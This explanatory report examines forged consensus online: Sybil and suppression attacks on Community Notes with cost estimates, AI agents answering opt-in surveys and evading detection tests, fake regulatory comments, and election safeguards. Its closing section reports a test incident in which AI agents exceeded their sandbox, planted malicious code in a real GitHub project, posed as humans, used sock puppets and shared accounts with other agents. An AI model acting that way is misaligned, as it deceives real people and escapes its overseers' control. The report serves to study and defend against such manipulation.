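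In an invented example, a good item sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, and a bad one costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, and one who sells the bad item as good earns $8. If the seller loses a $7 deposit when a buyer exposes the lie, that lie earns only $1. Lying is less profitable than honesty on average if buyers expose more than four in seven lies. One buyer with proof is enough to trigger the penalty, so extra accounts don't help the seller. The simulation assumes that buyers can always prove what they received, which is harder in a real dispute.

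These experiments all concern shopping, but agents also write software. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of AI coding agents in 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. If these agents choose the software they build on by its star count, as many programmers do, fake stars will mislead them too, and they could repeat one bad choice across thousands of projects. But agents could easily check public information on whether other projects depend on a package. Most packages linked to fake star campaigns had no other projects depending on them.

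## Does it help to require agreement between opposed groups?

Star ratings and upvotes count support no matter who gives it, so an attacker only has to add more. A bridging algorithm requires agreement between opposed groups, which is harder to fake. Community Notes on X uses the best-documented algorithm of this kind. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to all its users only if raters with opposing views found it helpful.

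### How Community Notes scores a note

The algorithm predicts how each person will rate each note with a simple sum:

*predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The average is one number for the whole system, and leniency measures how readily each rater calls notes helpful. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, mostly between −1 and 1. If the rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the prediction.

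The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and these viewpoints closely track political ideology, as Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

The algorithm searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on a note's helpfulness is five times as heavy as the penalty on its viewpoint, so when viewpoint can explain the ratings, the algorithm attributes them mostly to viewpoint.

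Suppose raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1, and that the average and each person's leniency are both 0.17. Those two terms add up to 0.34. A helpful rating counts as 1, so the rest of the formula has to account for the remaining 0.66. The table shows the fitted values for a note with 70 ratings, which is about the average number on X.

| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
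|---|---|---|
| 70 from one camp, all helpful | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 63 helpful from one camp, 7 unhelpful from the other | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 35 from each camp, all helpful | 0 | 0.57 |

In the first row, every rater has a viewpoint of 1, so viewpoint and helpfulness would explain the ratings equally well. Because the penalty on viewpoint is lighter, the last term of the formula accounts for five sixths of the camp's support. In the third row, raising viewpoint would improve the predictions for one camp and worsen them for the other, so helpfulness alone has to explain the ratings.

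X normally displays a note only if its helpfulness score is above 0.40, so only the third note qualifies. The second note fails although 90 per cent of its raters liked it. By January 2025, about 60 per cent of all ratings on Community Notes were "helpful", but only 7.9 per cent of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status.

Some evidence suggests that the notes that pass are good. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own Community Notes team cites one study that found 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

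### Simulating both sides

The formula is vulnerable because it estimates a rater's viewpoint only from their ratings. If an account has rated notes the way a conservative would, the algorithm treats it as a conservative. One person could run some accounts that rate like conservatives and others that rate like progressives, then have them all endorse the same note.

In the example, if four accounts from the second camp rate the first note helpful, its score rises from 0.11 to 0.41. If four more accounts from the first camp do so instead, the score stays at 0.11, because the note already has plenty of support there. A forged rating from the second camp therefore raises the score far more than another rating from the first.

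*Gaming Consensus*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how well this would work on real notes. Researchers at Stanford and four members of X's Community Notes team wrote the paper and ran every test on a copy of the published data. In one simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes to acquire a chosen viewpoint. Their viewpoint scores ranged from −0.4 to 0.4, which covers both sides but not the extremes.

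The researchers then selected notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after two weeks. For each note, they estimated how many extra ratings would push it over the threshold. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
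| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure of 10.7 per cent assumes that attackers can take up any viewpoint that real raters hold. The simulated accounts reached only the narrower range of viewpoints, so 7.0 per cent is a better guide to what they could have done. Under either assumption, a few ratings can rescue a middling note much more easily than a bad one.

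The researchers also found that an unhelpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score. On a chart with raters' viewpoints along the bottom and their ratings up the side, the algorithm in effect draws the best-fitting straight line through the points and scores the note by the line's height at viewpoint zero. If all the raters are near −0.5 and like the note, the line is nearly flat. If a rater at −1 then dislikes the note, the left end of the line drops and the line tilts up to the right, so it is higher at viewpoint zero.

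### What the forgery would cost

*Gaming Consensus* estimates the cost of pushing one note over the threshold with ten ratings. An account costs $3 a month for a phone number. Each rating takes about ten seconds of work, which costs 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Software that predicts how the algorithm will place a note costs almost nothing, because X publishes its code and its ratings.

- Ten accounts at $3 each cost $30.
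- Ten ratings at 5 cents each cost $0.50.
- The total is $30.50.

AI can do little to lower this cost, because automating the ratings would save only 50 cents. The estimate includes only one month of phone service. If an attacker had to keep the numbers through the six-month wait for new accounts, the total would be $180.50.

The paper's most promising remedy is to count only a random sample of raters. If each account had a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample for a given note, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to expect ten ratings that count. The accounts would cost $3,000 instead of $30, while the cost of casting ten ratings would stay the same. Sampling would add no burden for real contributors, whereas a stricter identity check or a CAPTCHA would burden everyone.

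Sampling does not stop an attacker from reusing accounts. Suppose someone attacks 100 notes in a month. Without sampling, ten accounts and 1,000 ratings cost $80, or 80 cents a note. With sampling, using 1,000 accounts brings the cost back to $30.50 a note. An operator with many targets could afford that unless X noticed the same accounts turning up together.

### The checks X has added

X has deployed a version of sampling. Contributors often rate notes they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It now calculates a second score from the ratings it asked for, and does not display a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X asks about, so ten accounts among hundreds of thousands would rarely dominate the second score. The hundredfold increase applies only to the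 hypothetical 1 per cent sample and does not measure how well X's check works.

The cost estimate also leaves out several older safeguards:

- X looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates each score without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that does badly without them must gather more ratings.
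- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

Detecting groups is the most direct of these defences, because an attacker who reuses accounts leaves a clearer pattern with each reuse. Excluding the most active raters only matters once the attacker's accounts have rated a lot. The four-rating minimum adds very little protection, since the attack already supplies ratings from both sides.

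Displaying a note also draws new raters to it, and they may vote it back down. But in other ways the estimate makes an attack look harder than it is. The researchers' method of choosing ratings wasn't always the most efficient, and they didn't let the simulated attacker exploit how a rater's past leniency affects their influence. For example, an account with a history of harsh ratings has more influence when it approves of something.

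X has kept adjusting these defences. In May 2025 it released a "Robustness Update" to detect possible manipulation, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025).

### Suppressing accurate notes

Requiring both camps to agree gives each camp a veto. Someone can keep a corrective note off a post by withholding their own side's approval, without having to imitate the other side. The sampling check doesn't prevent this, because it can block a note but not restore one.

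Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested suppression with artificial data. They created 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, each note with a true helpfulness and a true viewpoint. The raters produced about 1.8 million ratings, spread across notes as unevenly as on X. Because the researchers had set the true values, they could check every decision the algorithm made.

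They then made some raters hostile. These raters scored poor notes normally but marked down any note that deserved to be displayed. When about 12 per cent of raters did this consistently, without coordinating with one another, the algorithm broke down and displayed only notes it should have rejected.

The sudden collapse comes from a filter meant to remove bad raters. It discards people whose ratings match the algorithm's own verdicts less than two thirds of the time. When there are only a few hostile raters, they disagree with the verdicts and the filter removes most of them. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings match and the filter keeps them.

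Hostile raters who attacked only one political side's notes needed to make up about 20 per cent of all raters to cut the share of those notes that was displayed from about 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The other side's notes were unaffected. When the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5 per cent could be enough.

These percentages represent many accounts. X's data from June 2025 contained ratings from about 1.15 million accounts. Twelve per cent of those is about 138,000, which would cost $415,000 a month at $3 each. Many of the 1.15 million may no longer be active, so the real figure could be much lower. An attacker targeting a single note would need far fewer accounts, and *Gaming Consensus* found that a handful of ratings could bring many displayed notes back below the threshold.

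The algorithm also made many mistakes when every rater was honest. In Truong and colleagues' baseline, which had no polarisation, it failed to display 30 to 40 per cent of the notes that deserved to be displayed, and a similar share of the notes it did display were undeserving. When raters differed widely in leniency, it missed more than 80 per cent of the deserving notes. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, nearly 80 per cent of those it displayed were undeserving.

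Much of the problem seems to come from having too few ratings. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only 1.3 per cent of the good notes. Many of the baseline errors also involved notes close to the cutoff. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as an error if the algorithm displays it, and on average the displayed notes were only about 1 per cent less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

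The simulation can't show how many of X's raters are hostile, or whether those hostile raters could tell which notes deserve display, as the simulated ones always could. It also assumes, as the algorithm does, that a single number captures a person's viewpoint. Truong and colleagues argue that this makes it an easy test, which the algorithm ought to pass. But the study focuses on the core formula and the filter for inaccurate raters, so the 12 per cent threshold may not be the breaking point of the whole system with all its safeguards.

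### Manipulation and deadlock on X

The clearest public evidence of manipulation so far involves real people. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes an X account called Shadow of Ezra, which claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note correcting the claim appeared within about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Reporters found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

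The timing suggests that the appeal worked, though notes can also lose their status without one. If each subscriber uses one account, a campaign like this is not a Sybil attack, so proof that every rater is a different person would not prevent it.

Ordinary disagreement can have the same effect as a campaign. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. A data feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, who received 21,870 votes in the two updates. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes pointing this out. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that none reached the threshold, but not for lack of ratings.

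Other evidence suggests that this case was not unusual. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) compared 1.9 million notes with data on political opinion in 13 countries, and attributed the undermoderation of divisive posts to the system's design. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that in October 2026 the ratings company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 per cent of a sample of posts making false claims about the US midterm elections.

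Requiring agreement between opposed groups makes suppression hard to detect. If a good note on a contested topic fails, an observer can't easily tell whether hostile accounts blocked it or honest partisans disagreed. A forged approval is easier to notice because the note appears publicly under the post.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes while only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinionated language. X then limits how many notes the writer may submit based on its success rate with raters, and notes rated unhelpful count against it. A writer with a 10 per cent success rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500.

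AI writers were soon producing most of the displayed notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. According to Miller and colleagues, X's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones in June. Its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings, partly because it deletes them when early ratings are poor.

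Raters seem to like AI notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Centrist raters were about ten percentage points more likely to find the AI notes helpful. The gap was similar among left-leaning raters and close to zero among right-leaning ones.

Even so, X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X lets AI writers add notes to a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The penalty on helpfulness stays the same however many ratings a note has, so it lowers the scores of notes with few ratings more. In the earlier example, 70 helpful ratings split evenly between the camps gave a score of 0.57, but 20 would give 0.43.

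An operator who writes notes with AI still needs raters to approve them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, published by Agents of Influence, describes an AI writer for election rumours and reports that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still fail. The raters therefore remain the main target for manipulation. X's AI writer may give the first few raters more power, because it can delete a note after only three or four ratings if its software predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

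In the longer run, the number of human raters may matter most. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the share of notes X displayed fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. Contributors whose first note is displayed are slightly more likely to write another, so competition from AI could discourage newcomers. But Miller and colleagues think AI notes will keep volunteer raters interested, because 29 per cent of ratings on their AI writer's notes go to notes that X eventually displays, compared with 17 per cent for the best human writers.

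If honest raters leave, a hostile group becomes more powerful without growing. Sixty hostile raters among 1,000 make up 6 per cent. If half of the 940 honest raters quit, the same sixty make up 11 per cent, just below the level at which Truong and colleagues' simulation collapsed.

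## Can online polls, petitions and public consultations still be trusted?

A national opinion poll often questions fewer than 2,000 people and treats their answers as representative of the whole country. In an American poll of 1,500 adults, each answer stands for more than 170,000 people, so ten false answers can misrepresent the views of more than 1.7 million.

Many cheaper polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign up with a panel company, often through an advertisement, and earn a small reward for each survey they complete. Anyone can join under an invented name, and the rewards give people a reason to join several times.

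### Westwood's synthetic respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys and tested whether the usual checks would catch it. One layer of the program reads the web page, transcribes the audio of any video and describes one frame from every three seconds of footage. A second layer, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), chooses the answer. The first layer then enters the answer as a person might, pausing for a plausible reading time, moving the mouse, and typing one key at a time with typos and corrections.

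Before each survey, the program gives the model a random persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. The model also sees its own earlier answers, which keeps the later ones consistent. For example, one 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at their sports events, because the children had grown up. The program uses the same prompt of about 500 words for every survey, with no guidance on particular questions.

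Pollsters use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood put 20 such checks to a model answering as 300 personas, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. That rate applies only to those 6,000 trials. Dartmouth College's press release mentions 43,000 tests, which is roughly the whole study's total of 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions, most of which were not attention checks.

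The model also hid what it could do. Some researchers try to expose AI by asking for something few people could do, such as reciting the US Constitution or writing code in the old programming language FORTRAN. The model declined 97.7 per cent of these requests, usually with some version of "don't know".

To save time, Westwood generated the test answers without the part of the program that types and moves the mouse. The pass rate therefore measures how well the model answers questions, but not whether the whole program could get past software that monitors typing.

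When Westwood added one instruction telling the model to favour the Republicans, the share of personas backing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent. The personas still reported the same mix of party loyalties, so a pollster who checked the sample's political balance would not have noticed the manipulation.

The program can also distort research without any such instruction. In a well-known experiment, people are more willing to support a military strike on a country if it is not a democracy. Support differed by about 9 percentage points among human participants in one replication and by about 34 among Westwood's personas. The model had usually predicted what the researchers expected to find.

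### Why ten answers can change the leader

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate ahead by 48 to 47 per cent. That is 720 answers against 705, so 16 extra answers for the trailing candidate would put them ahead. The table shows how many extra answers would reverse other leads, and what they would cost at Westwood's estimate of 5 cents per survey.

| Lead in a poll of 1,500 | Lead in answers | False answers needed | Cost of using the AI model |
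|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 9 | 10 | $0.50 |
| 1 point | 15 | 16 | $0.80 |
| 2 points | 30 | 31 | $1.55 |
| 3 points | 45 | 46 | $2.30 |

Westwood did the same exercise with seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. In each poll, between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. If the panel paid $1.50 per survey, the attacker would make money.

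Weighting can lower these numbers further, because pollsters give more weight to groups that their sample underrepresents. If young men make up 12 per cent of the population but only 6 per cent of the sample, each young man's answer counts about twice, so eight bots posing as young men have about the same effect as sixteen unweighted respondents.

Changing the leader in one close poll matters less than it seems, because chance often does the same. If a candidate is truly one point ahead, an untampered random poll of 1,500 people will show them behind about a third of the time, so careful readers treat 48 to 47 as a tie. Averaging many polls tends to cancel out chance errors, but not false answers that all favour one candidate. Thirty such answers shift the lead in a poll of 1,500 by about two points. If an attacker does this to five polls out of ten, the average lead moves by about one point,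 enough to hide a narrow lead.

The 5 cents covers only the AI model. An attacker also needs accounts on the panel, and the panel has to invite those accounts to the right survey. Westwood acknowledges this and adds that polls that recruit people at randomly chosen addresses are probably immune. The calculation shows how few false answers would have mattered in the seven polls, but not that anyone could have submitted them.

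### Are AI respondents already in the panels?

Survey researchers' main objection was that a program that can answer a survey can't necessarily stay undetected on a commercial panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that maintain panel accounts without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. Panels such as Prolific track each member's device and behaviour over time, so an agent would need a credible history as well as good answers.

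The journal that published Westwood's study rejected this reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. Their distinction is still sound, but their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right. According to his manuscript, he published everything except the scripts that submit answers to the survey site. Outsiders would need those scripts to test the program on a real panel.

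Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured what was actually happening. They tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person, and on AI agents with instructions to avoid detection. Five tests caught many agents and almost no people:

- One looked for unnatural typing, such as very even speed or too few keystrokes.
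- One asked for knowledge that few humans have.
- Two hid instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person doesn't see.
- One was Google's reCAPTCHA, in a version that scores behaviour without showing a puzzle.

They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each.

| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People watched in person | 2.4% |
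| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found much less. In a sample of 5,200 respondents, it detected AI agents in 11 to 16 per cent of MTurk responses and at most 1 per cent elsewhere. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which correctly classified all 125 AI and 124 human surveys in a trial. Westwood objected that nobody outside the company could check the detector.

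The two results may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues' tests could also flag people who paste in text or look up answers, while Prolific's detector is meant to catch agents working alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The Prolific-linked study also found that the responses it flagged were poor, whereas real chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The responses flagged on MTurk therefore probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

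Much of the bad data in online surveys comes from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of bad answers. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, 96 per cent used the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. Litman's team then interviewed some of the suspected bots by video and found people abroad taking surveys for money.

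Checks that catch careless people don't catch AI. Mercer's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) analyses a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who fell for this or three similar trap questions cut the share of people who said yes to almost everything from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Such questions never caught Westwood's AI program.

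Mercer also tested an identity check that kept only respondents whose name and address matched a national list of voters. Among those it kept, the share who said yes to almost everything rose to 12 per cent. Half the sample, mostly honest people, refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's. Credentials that don't reveal the holder's name might avoid part of this problem.

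Panel companies have added checks since Westwood's paper. CloudResearch's *AI bot threat to survey research* says that its Connect panel requires a government ID and a matching selfie. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* (2026) reports that its check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of human answers, and that 98.7 per cent of the answers it flags are AI-written. The second figure depends on how common AI answers are. If 10 in 1,000 answers are AI-written and the check catches them all, it will also flag about six of the 990 human ones, so more than a third of the answers it flags will be human.

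The best evidence that these defences have limits is Zhang and colleagues' own worst case. An expert who knew the tests built an agent that the tests never caught, although it didn't attempt reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't make money, but someone who wants to change a poll's result doesn't need to make a profit, and could get 52 answers for about $324. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often therefore helps more than making any one of them harder.

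### Damage from false samples

The Bible Society's 2025 report *The Quiet Revival* described a return to church in Britain, especially among the young, based on an opt-in survey by the polling company YouGov. In March 2026, YouGov said that some responses appeared to be fraudulent. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a 'faulty' survey* (2026) reports that YouGov's chief executive apologised.

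NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports figures from the British Social Attitudes survey, which samples addresses at random. The share of adults who attend a Christian service every week fell from 8 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025, and was 4 per cent among those under 35. Nobody has shown that AI produced the false answers, but they misled the public for about a year.

Surveys that use a public link instead of a panel are even easier to flood. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey that expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Thirty false responses a week would probably have been harder to spot than such a large surge.

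Someone can also invent a poll without surveying anyone, and checks on respondents do not prevent this. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* (2026) reports that an obscure firm, Median Strategies, admitted to inventing polls in Wisconsin and Los Angeles, which poll trackers had failed to vet.

### Choosing people instead of letting them volunteer

In a probability sample, the pollster decides whom to ask, so people cannot volunteer. The Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* explains that the centre picks homes at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post.

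Suppose a country has 100 million home addresses and a pollster sends invitations to 10,000 of them, chosen at random. An attacker would need to control 100,000 addresses to expect ten invitations, and a million email accounts would bring none. Community Notes also chooses raters at random, but from a pool of accounts, which an attacker can add to for a few dollars each. The poll draws from homes instead, which gives it a physical anchor even though people answer online.

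Someone invited to a survey can still let AI answer it, but only in their own place. The Pew Research Center calculates that five bot accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of its own panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at about $11 each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month. One person's AI answers also can't change the result much, because that person doesn't control anyone else's answers.

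Random invitations alone don't make a poll accurate. Most people ignore them, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, so pollsters have to weight the results to correct for this. The centre acknowledges that badly weighted probability polls have got recent elections wrong. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, argue that random sampling is no longer a reliable sign of quality. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of poll. But their objection is about accuracy, and random invitations still protect polls against volunteers.

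Governments can use the same method for deliberation. A citizens' assembly is a group of perhaps 100 people, chosen by lot, who meet to hear evidence and make recommendations. Suppose an operator has 1,000 real supporters in a country of 40 million adults. All of them would accept an invitation, but only one in twenty other adults would. The supporters then make up about 1 in 2,000 of those willing to serve, so the operator would win 0.05 of the 100 seats on average. Fake accounts add nothing, because the lottery doesn't draw from accounts. An assembly loses this protection for any written submissions it invites from the public, and members can still encounter AI swarms on their phones between meetings.

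### False comments on regulations

American agencies must let the public comment on proposed rules before adopting them, and most accept comments online from anyone. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic alike. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Without needing chatbots, a campaign for repeal paid for by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed, and one college student who opposed repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

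Planning Magazine reports that in June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules that would have added a fee to gas water heaters and furnaces. Its board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that it received more than 20,000 objections through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. When staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the objections, at least three said they had not written them.

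It is unclear how many of the 20,000 messages were false or how much of the text AI wrote. CiviClick's tools can help real supporters write letters, and some senders may have been genuine. Insiders told the newspaper that the messages almost certainly influenced the vote, while one board member who voted no cited the cost to households. The vote was 7 to 5, so it would have been tied if one member of the majority had switched and reversed if two had.

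The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) describes similar complaints from ten San Francisco Bay Area residents, who denied sending emails against clean air rules there, and from people in North Carolina, who knew nothing of messages in their names supporting a gas pipeline. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign.

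AI makes such campaigns harder to handle because it can word every letter differently. Staff can group 20,000 copies of a form letter and read it once, but reading 20,000 different letters at five minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Writing them with AI would cost about $30 at the price per comment given earlier.

The federal government's comment site, regulations.gov, had a simpler weakness. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed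 the question in September 2026.

### Was volume ever meant to count?

The law doesn't require federal agencies to weigh the number of comments on a proposed rule. Marcum and Paine, who have both had to answer public comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act focuses on the substance of the arguments. One engineer who shows that a proposed limit is unworkable should count for more than 100,000 people who dislike it. Marcum and Paine add that very large numbers of comments can bury the few that would improve a rule.

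An agency that follows the law strictly would lose time to a flood of false comments, but its decision should not change. In practice, though, comment totals reach the news and the decision-makers. Members of a regional board may reasonably care what residents think, but emails are a poor measure of that even when all of them are genuine, because the people who write are self-selected. The board would learn more from a random sample of 1,000 residents than from 20,000 emails.

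A petition on the UK Parliament's website that gets 100,000 signatures is considered for debate, but it doesn't change the law. A forged petition can therefore waste Parliament's time and attract press coverage, but a forged vote could do much more harm.

### What binding elections protect

In the online poll of 600 against 400, 201 extra accounts reversed the result for about $20. In an election with the same margin, an attacker needs 201 extra ballots. Each one requires a name on the electoral roll that officials will accept and, at a polling station, a person to collect the ballot. Someone can vote in another voter's name, but they have to appear in front of staff and risk prosecution each time. The work and risk increase with every vote and recur at every election. Maleki and colleagues found the same property in resources that nobody can stockpile.

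The secret ballot helps prevent vote buying because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Postal voting weakens this protection, since someone can watch the voter fill in the ballot, but it keeps the limit of one ballot per registered person. Internet voting would keep that limit only if officials could tell that each vote came from the registered voter and not from someone with their password.

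None of this protects what happens before the vote. False polls can convince donors, and supporters who don't want to waste a vote, that a candidate will lose, and an AI swarm can spend months trying to change voters' beliefs. Confidence in the result is also vulnerable, as the rumour about Spencer Pratt's missing votes showed in Los Angeles. Where officials keep paper ballots, they can answer such a rumour by recounting them in front of observers. The operator of an online poll can't answer it this way, because recounting the same accounts gives the same total.

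## Do AI systems forge support on their own initiative?

People create fake GitHub stars and political AI swarms to get a result they want. But in July 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, saw a model invent supporters for its own work without being told to deceive anyone.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI measures hacking ability by giving AI agents a simulated computer network and asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. One agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one long effort.

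That agent, running on Mythos 5, had first tried permitted methods and failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the model detected that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub. It planned to reach the machine by planting malicious code in a GitHub project, and chose one whose developers were not involved in the test.

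Outsiders can propose changes to open-source software projects, and a maintainer decides whether to accept them. Mythos 5 proposed a change that contained malicious code and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer then ran some of the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers about it. In response, the model used a sock puppet to endorse the change on the project's public page and vouch for it by email.

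The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that Mythos 5 passed off the malicious part of its change as an accident and timed its endorsements to look like independent feedback. The maintainer still refused the change, and Mythos 5 was pressing for approval when the run reached its text limit.

This synthetic consensus had an audience of a few people. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen this kind of social engineering aimed at real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

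### Agents that shared accounts

One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The Record describes rules that one agent wrote for the others, explaining how to avoid exhausting a shared limit on requests and asking them to share any solutions.

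Because several agents shared one account, counting accounts would have underestimated the number of participants, whereas a Sybil attack inflates the count. An account that passes from one agent to another also keeps its history, so that history is a poor guide to how its current user will behave.

AISI meant the runs to be separate trials, but some agents may have misbehaved partly because an earlier agent had left them the means to do so. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent cases would be.

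### What the test conditions explain

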